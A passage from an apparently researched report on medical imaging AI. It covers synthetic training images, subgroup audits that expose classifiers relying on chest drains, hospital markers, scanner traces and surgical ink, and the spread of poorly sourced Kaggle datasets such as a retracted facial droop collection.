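| Precision (share of flagged patients who are sick) | +7.8% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice coefficient | +1.2% |

The Dice coefficient measures how well an outline drawn by software, for example around a tumour, overlaps with the correct one. When researchers replaced all the real images with synthetic ones, results generally got worse, and the median Dice coefficient fell by 10.2%.

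These are relative changes, so a gain of 4.3% raises an accuracy of 80% to 83.4%, not 84.3%. They are also unweighted medians, so a small study counts as much as a large one, and a single study can contribute several results. The reviewers could not calculate a proper pooled effect because more than 80% of the studies gave incomplete information on sample sizes or uncertainty.

The review and the experiments by He and colleagues mostly measured different things. He and colleagues found that image quality fell over four generations in generators that no longer received any real data. The gains in the review come from classifiers trained on all their real images plus synthetic ones. Where the two sources made similar comparisons, their results are closer. Both found losses when synthetic images replaced real ones. He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding synthetic images to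 real ones, and the review's median gain of 4% is compatible with many individual studies having found no gain or a loss. On the review's scale, the changes in accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured range from −7.7% to +2.4% for uncorrected images and from +1.9% to +12.4% for corrected ones.

A generator trained only on a hospital's own X-rays cannot contain more information about disease than those X-rays do, so replacing them with synthetic images can only lose information. Adding synthetic images can still help, because a classifier rarely extracts everything from a small dataset. Varied copies can make it less dependent on accidental features of individual images, and extra examples of a rare disease can keep it from ignoring that disease. But synthetic images also carry traces of the generator and tend to show typical cases. Whether adding them helps overall depends on how much real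 data there was and how good the generator is.

A generator trained elsewhere can add new information, which matters most for hospitals with little data of their own. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* began with a classifier trained on only 181 real bone scans from one centre. Its AUROC in internal testing was 0.436, no better than guessing. The paper reports that synthetic scans improved how well such models work on new data. The low baseline left plenty of room for improvement, so a hospital with 20,000 scans should not expect the same gain.

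Replacing real images with synthetic ones does not always fail either. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes classifiers that use microscope images to distinguish acute myeloid leukaemia from healthy donors' marrow, and one subtype of the disease from others. As the researchers replaced the real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%, accuracy on real patients remained largely stable. The review excluded microscope images, so this study is not among its 160. Perhaps the difference between leukaemia and healthy marrow is coarse enough to remain visible despite a generator's errors, while a hairline fracture is too fine. The networks were also pre-trained, so they did not have to learn everything from the synthetic images.

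The review's median gain may be too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a new generator if it improves their results, and the review included only peer-reviewed articles. It rated only 60 of the 160 studies as having a low risk of bias. One concern was poor separation between the data used to build the generator and the test data. If a generator trains on patients who later appear in the test set, its images can carry features of those patients into the classifier's training and inflate the test results.

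A team testing whether synthetic images help its own classifier should therefore set aside real patients for testing before it trains the generator. It should then compare three classifiers on these patients: one trained on real images alone, one with ordinary augmentation and one with synthetic images. If the classifier trained with synthetic images does no better than the one trained with ordinary augmentation, the team has little reason to accept the generator's traces in its training data.

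## Audits of trained models: reliance on drains, markers and scanner traces

In the experiments on training data, the researchers knew which images were synthetic or mislabelled because they had added them. Hospitals have no such list for signals that enter the data by accident. An audit therefore starts with a suspicion about a trained model, for example that it responds to a tube or a lead letter, and tests whether the model's errors fit that suspicion.

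### Splitting the test images

The auditor labels each test image for the suspected signal as well as for the disease. This gives four groups: sick and healthy patients, each with and without the signal. The result then depends on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose that 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a chest drain, and that a worthless model detects only the drain. Its AUROC would be:

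| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All sick against all healthy | 0.85 |
| Sick with a drain against all healthy | 0.95 |
| Sick without a drain against all healthy | 0.45 |
| Sick against healthy, only patients with a drain | 0.50 |
| Sick against healthy, only patients without a drain | 0.50 |
| Sick without a drain against healthy with one | 0 |

If the auditor splits both the sick and the healthy patients by whether they have a drain, the AUROC gap between the two groups disappears, because drains cannot help the model tell sick from healthy when everyone in a group has one or no one does. The warning sign is then an overall AUROC higher than the AUROC in either group.

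Calibration tests can also miss a model's reliance on drains. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training matches a network's probabilities to the disease rate in each group. If 75% of the training patients with drains are sick and 25% of those without, an otherwise uninformative X-ray scores 75% with a drain and 25% without. Both scores are correct on test images from the same source, so the model looks well calibrated. The fault appears only on test images where the disease is equally common in both groups, because the correct score is then the same with and without a drain. On such a set, a pneumothorax classifier they built on the foundation model MedImageInsight was overconfident for patients with drains and underconfident for the rest.

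### The chest drain

Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) show a patient who already has a drain to let the air out. The drain is often easier to see than the thin edge of the lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered a network's reliance on drains by examining its mistakes, as they report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The network was a copy of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, trained on 14 diagnoses in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The team then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain,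 and found an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with one and 0.77 for cases without.

The network was weakest on untreated patients, who most need a warning because pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The overall AUROC of 0.87 matched the published result for this kind of network and did not reveal this weakness, since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain.

Among the images that the network flagged, 90% of those with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 60% of those without. This second gap is weaker evidence, because some of it would appear even without a shortcut if pneumothorax is more common among patients with drains. The three AUROC figures are also slightly inconsistent if both subgroups were compared with the same healthy patients, because the overall figure would then be the weighted average of the subgroup figures, 0.91 rather than 0.87. The paper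 does not specify the comparison group.

The team also tried to find the problem without labelling drains. Software sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters by the network's internal features, and the team compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person looking through both would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

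Newer networks have a similar weakness. CLIP-based models learn by matching images with text, in this case X-rays with radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on the NIH images, using a precision-based measure adjusted for how common the disease is. Five of the six models scored higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. According to the abstract, all six did, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. CXR-CLIP did worse than guessing on pneumothorax in another collection, so it had little accuracy to lose and its exception is not reassuring.

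### Easier cases or a shortcut?

A gap between subgroups does not prove that a model uses the drain, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. A working drain makes the pneumothorax smaller, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner's finding that the NIH collection has positive labels on images taken after treatment. If no air remains around the lung, a model can match such a label only by using something else, such as the drain.

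A model's performance can also differ between groups of images when no outside signal is involved. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. If a hospital marker happened to be rarer on images of subtle fractures, an auditor would find that the model detected a smaller share of fractures on images without the marker, even if the model did not use the marker.

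One remedy is to compare pneumothoraces of similar size. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* did this for CheXNet. The network performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when patients had no tube, and notably better when they had one. Size alone therefore does not explain the difference, though pneumothoraces of equal size can still differ in how visible they are. This comparison requires radiologists to measure each pneumothorax. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* describes a collection built for this purpose, with 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, annotated for tubes and for the size and location of any pneumothorax.

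Another remedy is to include healthy patients with drains. Kina and Petersen trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had a drain and 75% of the others did not. The AUROC was 0.995 for sick patients with a drain against healthy ones without, but only 0.23 for sick patients without a drain against healthy ones with one. Something must have raised the scores of the healthy patients in the second comparison, most likely the drain. If the network had simply failed to see difficult lesions, it would have been guessing, and the AUROC would have been near 0.5.

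The size of this effect is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary hospital, because the researchers chose the training proportions. They also kept only images that another program had confidently classified as having or lacking a drain, so the drains were probably easy to see. The test set had just 25 images in each of the four groups, which gives the 0.23 a standard error of about 0.07, but it is still far from 0.5. The network still detected the disease to some extent, since both AUROC figures became 0.73 when Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without drains.

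*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes and skin folds among the common causes of false alarms. An audit that compares subgroups only among patients with pneumothorax cannot detect these errors, so it also needs patients who have tubes but no pneumothorax.

### Hospitals and scanners as a clue

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model can exploit the hospital an image came from. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone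 and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, regardless of what the X-rays showed, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

To use this rule, a network must recognise which hospital an image came from. A second network did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The side markers were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Image processing and compression may have left traces throughout the images.

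A network can recognise a hospital without using it for diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites evidence that networks often encode age or sex, but that this does not always make their predictions unfair. Zech and colleagues tested whether networks used the hospital to diagnose pneumonia by changing only how common the disease was at each one. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

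| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the network seemed to perform better but did worse elsewhere. This pattern holds whichever hospital has more pneumonia, so easier cases at one hospital cannot be the main reason. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is based on far more cases.

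Using data from a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

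COVID-19 detectors showed an extreme version of the same fault. In 2020, many teams trained them on sick patients from one source and healthy patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. They report an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on images from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, whose sick and healthy patients came from the same region, did no better. Its AUROC fell from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on the first collection. Even in the Spanish collection, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years.

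The team tested other explanations for the drop in accuracy. Simpler networks lost just as much, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so it was not caused by patients whose disease did not show on the X-ray. Swapping the side markers between a sick patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's shifted the scores far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

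When the study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) wrote that the models ignored clinically significant signs. The preprint makes a weaker claim, attributing a minority of the performance to real disease. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut. Networks recognised the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. A model that relies on these may therefore keep its accuracy wherever they are linked to the disease in the same way.

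Better curated datasets can avoid at least some of these traces. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between sick and healthy patients in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found no such difference in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Looking inside MedCLIP

A subgroup audit examines only a model's final answers. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) also examined the earlier stages of processing. MedCLIP, one of the six models in Sourget's audit, has an image network that processes an X-ray in 16 successive blocks. The team left the network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, one to the output of each block and one at the end. Each probe learned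 to diagnose the disease from what the network had computed up to that point.

A network's early blocks mostly capture fine texture, and later ones capture objects. An earlier experiment with artificial signals had found that networks pick up noise spread across the whole image in early blocks and local marks in later ones. Following that experiment, Pedersen and colleagues expected networks to pick up scanner noise in early blocks and chest drains in later ones.

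On the NIH images, the final probe's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported, but it does not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also split the healthy patients by whether they had a drain, so even a model that detected only drains would have the same AUROC in both groups.

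The probe was also overconfident, though slightly less so for patients with drains. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can be badly calibrated for many reasons. For example, pneumothorax was more than three times as common in the test images as in the training images, although this would normally make scores too low rather than too high.

The probes' confidence, measured as how far the score was from 50%, stayed low until block 13 and then rose, most for patients with a pneumothorax. A local signal such as a drain could explain this, but so could the edge of a collapsed lung, and confidence also rose for patients without drains. Among healthy patients, confidence was higher for those with a drain, but the measure does not show whether the drain moved their scores towards disease or away from it.

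The evidence about scanners comes from PadChest, a Spanish collection with images from two makes of machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at block 3, as one would expect from diffuse noise. For an enlarged heart, the curves for the two machines stayed close together and did not look like those of a shortcut. The training data may explain the difference. Enlarged hearts were about equally common on both machines, but pneumothorax was over seven times as common on the Philips images, so the scanner helped to predict the label only for pneumothorax. However, the Imaging Dynamics images also have a letter R in the corner, and the team could not separate its effect from that of the noise.

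The PadChest test set also had only 82 pneumothorax images, 78 from Philips machines and 4 from Imaging Dynamics. The AUROC was 0.801 for Philips, 0.852 for Imaging Dynamics and 0.875 overall. An overall AUROC above both of the others is the warning sign described earlier, and ranking all Philips images first would alone give 0.73. But each of the four positive Imaging Dynamics images accounts for a quarter of that group's AUROC, which has a standard error of about 0.12, more than twice the difference between the two machines' AUROCs. The group's calibration curve is even less reliable because it divides the same four cases among several ranges of predicted risk.

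### Errors in the audit's own data

Pedersen and colleagues then looked at the images themselves. In the NIH collection, they found impossible or wrongly entered ages and an image that was entirely grey. In PadChest, they found duplicate images and records, patients with conflicting entries for sex, and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

The errors in the drain labels affect the audit most. People labelled the drains in the NIH images that show a pneumothorax, but a network trained by Sourget and colleagues labelled all the other images. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three contained a drain despite the label "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but according to the labels, 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, which is hardly believable even in a hospital with very sick patients. The network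 probably mistook other tubes for drains.

Errors in labels made by software tend to hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. If a third of the "no drain" images contain a drain, the two groups become more alike, and so do the model's results on them. When an audit using such labels finds a small gap, a person should check a random sample of the labels before anyone takes the result as reassuring.

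### Audits of products

Most of these audits examined research models, but *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and again with it, then cropped the ink out of the pictures.

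| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among the 107 harmless moles from 17 to 58. Each row covers the same moles, so differences in how hard they are to classify cannot explain the change. This makes the evidence stronger than any comparison between different patients. The AUROC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised most scores together and largely preserved their order. An audit that reported only the AUROC would have missed most of the harm. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink more often than harmless moles did, but they did not test this.

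Pneumothorax products are harder to audit in this way because clinicians don't insert drains just to test software. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a description on the website of the software company Harrison.ai, sets out a subgroup audit with 2,557 X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists judged whether a pneumothorax and a drain were present, which avoids the labelling problem in the NIH images. The hypothesis was that performance would not differ significantly between subgroups. Such a test should also report the confidence interval of each difference, because a difference that matters to patients can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small subgroup.

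Radiologists may look harder for a pneumothorax when they see a drain on an X-ray, and using CT as the reference also avoids this problem. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* paired X-rays taken with patients lying down with CT scans. For patients with a pneumothorax, the two were usually taken within about an hour of each other. CT showed 136 pneumothoraces, counting each side of the chest separately. The researchers excluded 22 of these because doctors had inserted a drain between the two examinations, so the CT no longer matched the X-ray. This also removed cases in which a newly inserted drain could have revealed the diagnosis.

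## Recorded cases: public datasets, teaching collections and fraud

Auditors of trained models usually have to infer faults in the data from a model's errors. In some recorded cases, anyone who opened the image folder could have seen the fault, but researchers trained medical software on the images anyway. A recent, well-documented example is a collection of faces that supposedly showed stroke patients.

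### The facial droop photographs

The collection, titled "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", was on Kaggle, a Google website where users share datasets and compete to build models from them. Its creator described it as 1,024 images of different patients, for educational use. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) quotes the creator's note that the pictures came from Google Images and were meant for an experiment in generating images.

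Many of the people in the stroke images had not had a stroke. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes repeated pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, along with infants and many people with Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve. A blog post by Smut Clyde also describes drawings, a photograph labelled "River Blindness" and pictures from a plastic surgeon's before-and-after pages. The post is polemical and relies partly on Retraction Watch, but Retraction Watch also published screenshots of the folder.

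The title names facial droop, a sign with many causes. *Facial Paralysis Recognition Using Face Mesh-Based Learning* (2023) used the same 1,024 images as examples of facial paralysis in general, which is closer to what many of them show. Labeling them "stroke" is a much stronger claim, and nobody had confirmed that diagnosis for the people pictured.

In *Real-time monitoring system for early stroke detection based on fog computing*, published in *Scientific Reports* on December 27, 2025, Mohamed, Amer and colleagues used the collection to train a stroke detector. They proposed a camera that photographs a patient every 15 seconds and sends the picture to a hospital computer, where a neural network judges whether the face shows a stroke and, if so, alerts a doctor. They trained the network on two Kaggle collections, with 3,332 stroke faces and 3,407 normal ones in total, and reported a mean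 accuracy of 99.05%. They used no hospital images and suggested further validation with hospital data.

Even if the results were sound, the system would raise too many false alarms. At the paper's reported specificity of 98.7%, the network would flag about 25 of the 1,920 pictures taken of a healthy person who sits in front of the camera for eight hours. In practice, the alarms would probably cluster on people whose faces are naturally uneven.

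Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson found the paper by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke". They used a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, and found that many of the people pictured had Bell's palsy. Retraction Watch reported the problem in May 2026, and the journal added a warning to the paper after the reporters contacted its publisher, Springer Nature.

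The journal retracted the paper on June 29. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* quotes the editors' explanation that they could not verify the dataset through its original source and that it appeared to show identifiable people, with no information on ethical oversight or confirmed diagnoses. The editors also removed the paper's text to protect those people's privacy.

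Barnett had told Kaggle, without success, that the collection was "scientific nonsense". He then matched four of the collection's photographs to an older paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about the copyright violation. By July, Kaggle had removed the collection.

The page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it tells the uploader why a dataset was removed, but did not answer when asked how it informs people who use the data. Anyone who downloaded the folder earlier still has it and may never learn why it disappeared. At least two more papers published in 2026 used the data.

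### What came from the dental journal

Barnett matched four photographs, several of which appear to show a minor. Retraction Watch does not name the paper they came from. *Management of Bell's Palsy* (Araujo, Azenha and colleagues, 2008) is a plausible but unconfirmed source. It appeared in the same journal and reports on two girls, aged 11 and 12, in sets of four photographs.

If it is correct, the case shows how much information can be lost when a picture moves from a journal to a dataset. Each set shows one girl attempting four movements, such as smiling or closing her eyes, so a collection that counts each picture as a patient would count her four times. The paper also has four photographs of the older girl after she recovered, with a normal smile. A reader of the caption would know that these show a healthy face, but software that labels every picture by the article's title would label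 them as Bell's palsy.

The girls' doctors photographed them to show other clinicians what the condition looks like and how it can resolve. Barnett objects that people who agree to be photographed for this purpose do not expect a stranger to post their faces for anyone to download.

### What the network could have learned

Doctors use the forehead to help distinguish stroke from Bell's palsy. Both halves of the brain control the forehead, so a stroke usually weakens only the lower part of one side of the face, and the patient can still raise both eyebrows. Bell's palsy affects the facial nerve itself and usually paralyses the forehead too. A network trained on Bell's palsy photographs mislabelled "stroke" may therefore learn to associate a real physical sign, a smooth, motionless forehead on one side, with stroke, when that sign is a reason to suspect something else.

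The network could also have learned to recognise where the pictures came from. The droop collection apparently contained no healthy faces, so the normal ones must have come from the second collection. If Mohamed and colleagues used all 1,024 droop images, these made up 31% of the stroke class. A network that recognised only this source, perhaps by its sharpness or compression, would classify 66% of the images correctly. The team cropped the pictures to the face, which removes background such as a red carpet but leaves traces of compression.

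The way the team made extra training images may partly explain the large gap between 66% and 99%. They enlarged the collection from 6,739 to 16,522 images by adding rotated, shifted, zoomed and mirrored copies, and tested the network in ten rounds on different portions of the data. A tenth of the original stroke photographs is about 333, so missing one would give a sensitivity of 99.7%, and missing none would give 100%. The paper reports 99.76% for the best round, which is impossible with 333 photographs, or with the 666 in a fifth of the class. That figure fits two errors among about 830 images, roughly a tenth of the 8,150 in the enlarged stroke class.

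This suggests that the team split the images after making the copies. Each photograph had about 2.5 versions on average, so most test images would then have had a near-copy in the training set. The network could have scored well by recognising photographs it had been trained on, and duplicates in the original folder would have made this easier.

The second collection is also hard to check. Smut Clyde writes that somebody copied it without permission from an AI researcher's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that at least two other papers used it before it disappeared from Kaggle.

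### Two tables of patients that nobody can trace

Before Barnett and Gibson came across the face collection, they investigated two other Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both are tables without images, in which each row supposedly describes a patient, with entries such as body mass index and smoking status. They are relevant here because they are the best-measured example of how data of unknown origin spread through medical research.

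Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) scored the provenance of both datasets in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, published in *BMC Medicine*. They used nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. The items include when, where, why and how the data were collected. The datasets met none of the nine, according to the university's statement (QUT, 2026).

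A score of zero means that the documentation is missing, which can also be true of real patient data. The datasets' contents are stronger grounds for suspicion. Retraction Watch reports that they held thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, although real medical records usually have many gaps. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that the data are authentic, which is a weaker claim than saying they were invented.

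They then traced who had used the datasets. They counted 124 papers in the preprint of February 2026, the figure Retraction Watch gives, and 125 in the published article.

| Use of the two datasets | Number |
|---|---|
| Studies that built prediction models from them | 125 |
| Review articles that cite these models | 86 |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Other models built into computer or phone tools | 11 |
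| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
| Articles retracted by July 10, 2026 | 7 |

The figure for computer and phone tools comes from The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, which adds that two of the tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. The article describes the three models in the third row as "likely applied" in practice, and its caution is justified. Retraction Watch's account of the preprint mentions one article whose model was to be used at a hospital in Indonesia, another whose authors said their model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. If these are the three models, the evidence is the developers' own statements, one of which describes a plan. Those statements do not show how many patients received a prediction or whether a wrong one harmed anybody.

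Researchers often defended the data by pointing to earlier use. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. *Scientific Reports* retracted that paper in April. In July, a preprint justified using the stroke table on the grounds that more than 100 articles had already used it, a figure taken from Barnett's work criticising the table.

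The papers also contradict each other about where the table's stroke patients came from. Two mention clinics in Bangladesh, while others mention clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these authors are "clearly lying". Some may have copied the claim from another paper in good faith.

Reviews can make such data look more credible, because readers see a summary of the results and seldom look up the original source. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (2024), a systematic review, included ten articles based on Kaggle data, three based on electronic health records and two based on disease registries. Kaggle hosts many datasets, so some of the ten may have used better ones. But several could have analysed the same file, and a reader who saw all ten reach similar accuracy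 might count each as a separate confirmation.

Gibson and Barnett picked these datasets because they looked suspicious, so they cannot say how common the problem is. Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets. If the team draws them at random and finds ten unusable, the true share of unusable datasets on Kaggle would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Kaggle says that synthetic data are legitimate for testing software but not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions, and that it relies on users to report where data came from.

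### From teaching material to training data

The children's photographs in the dental journal were teaching material before they were used as data. Engineers like such images because they are free and already have a diagnosis. But authors and lecturers choose and prepare them to make a point to human readers, and some of that preparation can mislead a network.

Arrows are the most obvious example, and an earlier section described exam questions with marks that hint at the answer. Cropping can also hint at the diagnosis, but less visibly. An author who wants to show a small fracture crops the image to the area around it, while normal X-rays tend to be shown whole, so a network can learn that a close-up means disease. Figures with several panels often have one caption that covers both a healthy and a diseased example, so software that pairs every panel with the whole caption attaches the wrong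 words to some of them. Networks that learn from images and text together are particularly vulnerable to this.

Lecture videos add a moving pointer and on-screen text, and they contain many nearly identical frames. *Facial Paralysis Recognition Using Face Mesh-Based Learning* used a public set of 32 YouTube videos of 21 patients and took six frames per second, so one minute gives 360 frames of the same person. If engineers divide the frames at random between training and test sets, a network can pass the test by recognising the 21 faces, so they need to keep all of a patient's frames in the same set.

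The same paper took its healthy faces from two collections and its paralysed faces from two others. This fault also misled the COVID-19 detectors, whose positive X-rays came partly from publications and websites. *palsynet data*, another set of Bell's palsy faces from YouTube, partly avoids it by taking people with and without the condition from the same kind of source. It has one video per person, which makes it easy to split the data by patient. Its diagnoses still come from whoever described the original video.

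Testing a network on textbook cases can overstate how well it will detect disease in patients, even if the test is properly run and the images carry no misleading marks. Cropping the images or splitting the data differently cannot fix this. Suppose a network detects 98% of obvious cases of a disease and 60% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 94% on a teaching collection in which 90% of cases are obvious, but 75% in a clinic where only 40% are obvious.

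### Copies, mistaken contents and false origins

Copies of a faulty dataset can keep circulating after one website removes it. Smut Clyde reports that in 2019 a retired engineer gathered 2,940 photographs of children from the internet and uploaded them to Kaggle, with half labelled as autistic. After Kaggle took them down, he shared them elsewhere and other users uploaded their own versions, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. The news site The Transmitter counted more than 90 papers and preprints that used some version, and Retraction Watch says that Springer Nature had acted on nearly 40 publications by December 2025.

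Copies under different names can also ruin a test that looks independent. If the larger version contains all 2,940 original photographs, they make up 87% of it. A team that trains on the original and tests on the larger version would believe its test data were new. A network that had memorized every original photograph and classified 60% of the new ones correctly would score 95%.

Researchers sometimes reuse a dataset that does not contain what they say it does. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, found that three papers reported using her open dataset to test lie detection from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), although it contains none. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images that never came with blood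 types. If someone attached blood types at random, a model tested on images kept properly separate from its training images should do no better than guessing. Good results would then point to duplicate images, some trace of how a person sorted the files, or invented numbers.

The creators of a dataset are well placed to notice such misuse. Wolsink, for example, knew what her own files contained. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, asked to review a paper, recognised from its abstract that the authors had used brain scans she had published four years earlier. Someone who uploads a folder of pictures from an image search lacks this knowledge, because they never met the patients.

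Authors can also name a respectable source but show images from another. EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs from a US eye-care network, was used in a 2015 Kaggle competition. The competition's rules did not allow contestants to share the images outside Kaggle, though unofficial copies circulate. Smut Clyde reports that Jabbar and colleagues said they had used EyePACS in a 2022 paper on diabetic eye disease, but showed photographs from a 2012 study of patients in Saudi Arabia. They denied this on PubPeer. A correction in July 2024 then added a citation of the 2012 study to the figure.

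The wrong illustrations leave a reader unsure which images the team used to train its network, though they do not prove that it used the wrong ones. A hospital that wanted to check the training data would not know which images to examine.

Smut Clyde suspects that paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, produced many of the articles based on Kaggle data. Most of the evidence, such as long lists of irrelevant citations, is circumstantial and does not prove that any one article came from a mill. If a mill invented the results, there may be no trained network that could harm a patient directly, but the reported accuracy can still end up in a review and influence which methods other researchers try.

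### Tampering with a patient's own images

None of these cases involves someone changing a patient's scan to deceive a doctor, an insurer or a court. The experiments in earlier sections show that such fraud is possible, but not how often it happens. Mirsky and colleagues altered scans on a working hospital's network as a test, and the warnings about edited pulse videos in insurance claims came from researchers rather than from an investigation.

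Fraud may not require editing an image. A claimant could, for instance, submit another person's genuine X-ray with the claimant's name attached, and the picture would contain no trace of manipulation.

A lack of published cases would be weak evidence that such fraud is rare. The droop photographs were public, so a statistician could search for their origins without anyone's permission, but hospital archives and insurance files are closed to outsiders. If someone removes a tumour from a scan and the cancer later becomes obvious, the doctors may conclude that the radiologist missed it or that it grew quickly. An insurer that detects a forged image can reject the claim without publishing anything.

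If investigators detected one forgery in 20 and one detected case in ten became public, only one forgery in 200 would become public. After 100 forgeries, there would still be a 61% chance of no published case. These rates are invented, but they show that when few cases come to light, a lack of published cases is weak evidence that no forgery has occurred.

An insurer could learn more by drawing a random sample of claims and asking the clinic that took each image for its own copy. If all the images in a sample of 300 claims matched, probably fewer than 1% of all claims would have an image that differs from the clinic's copy. This check would also expose a claim that used another person's X-ray, if the clinic had recorded the right patient. It would miss any change made in the clinic's archive.

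## Tests of detectors and records of origin for single images

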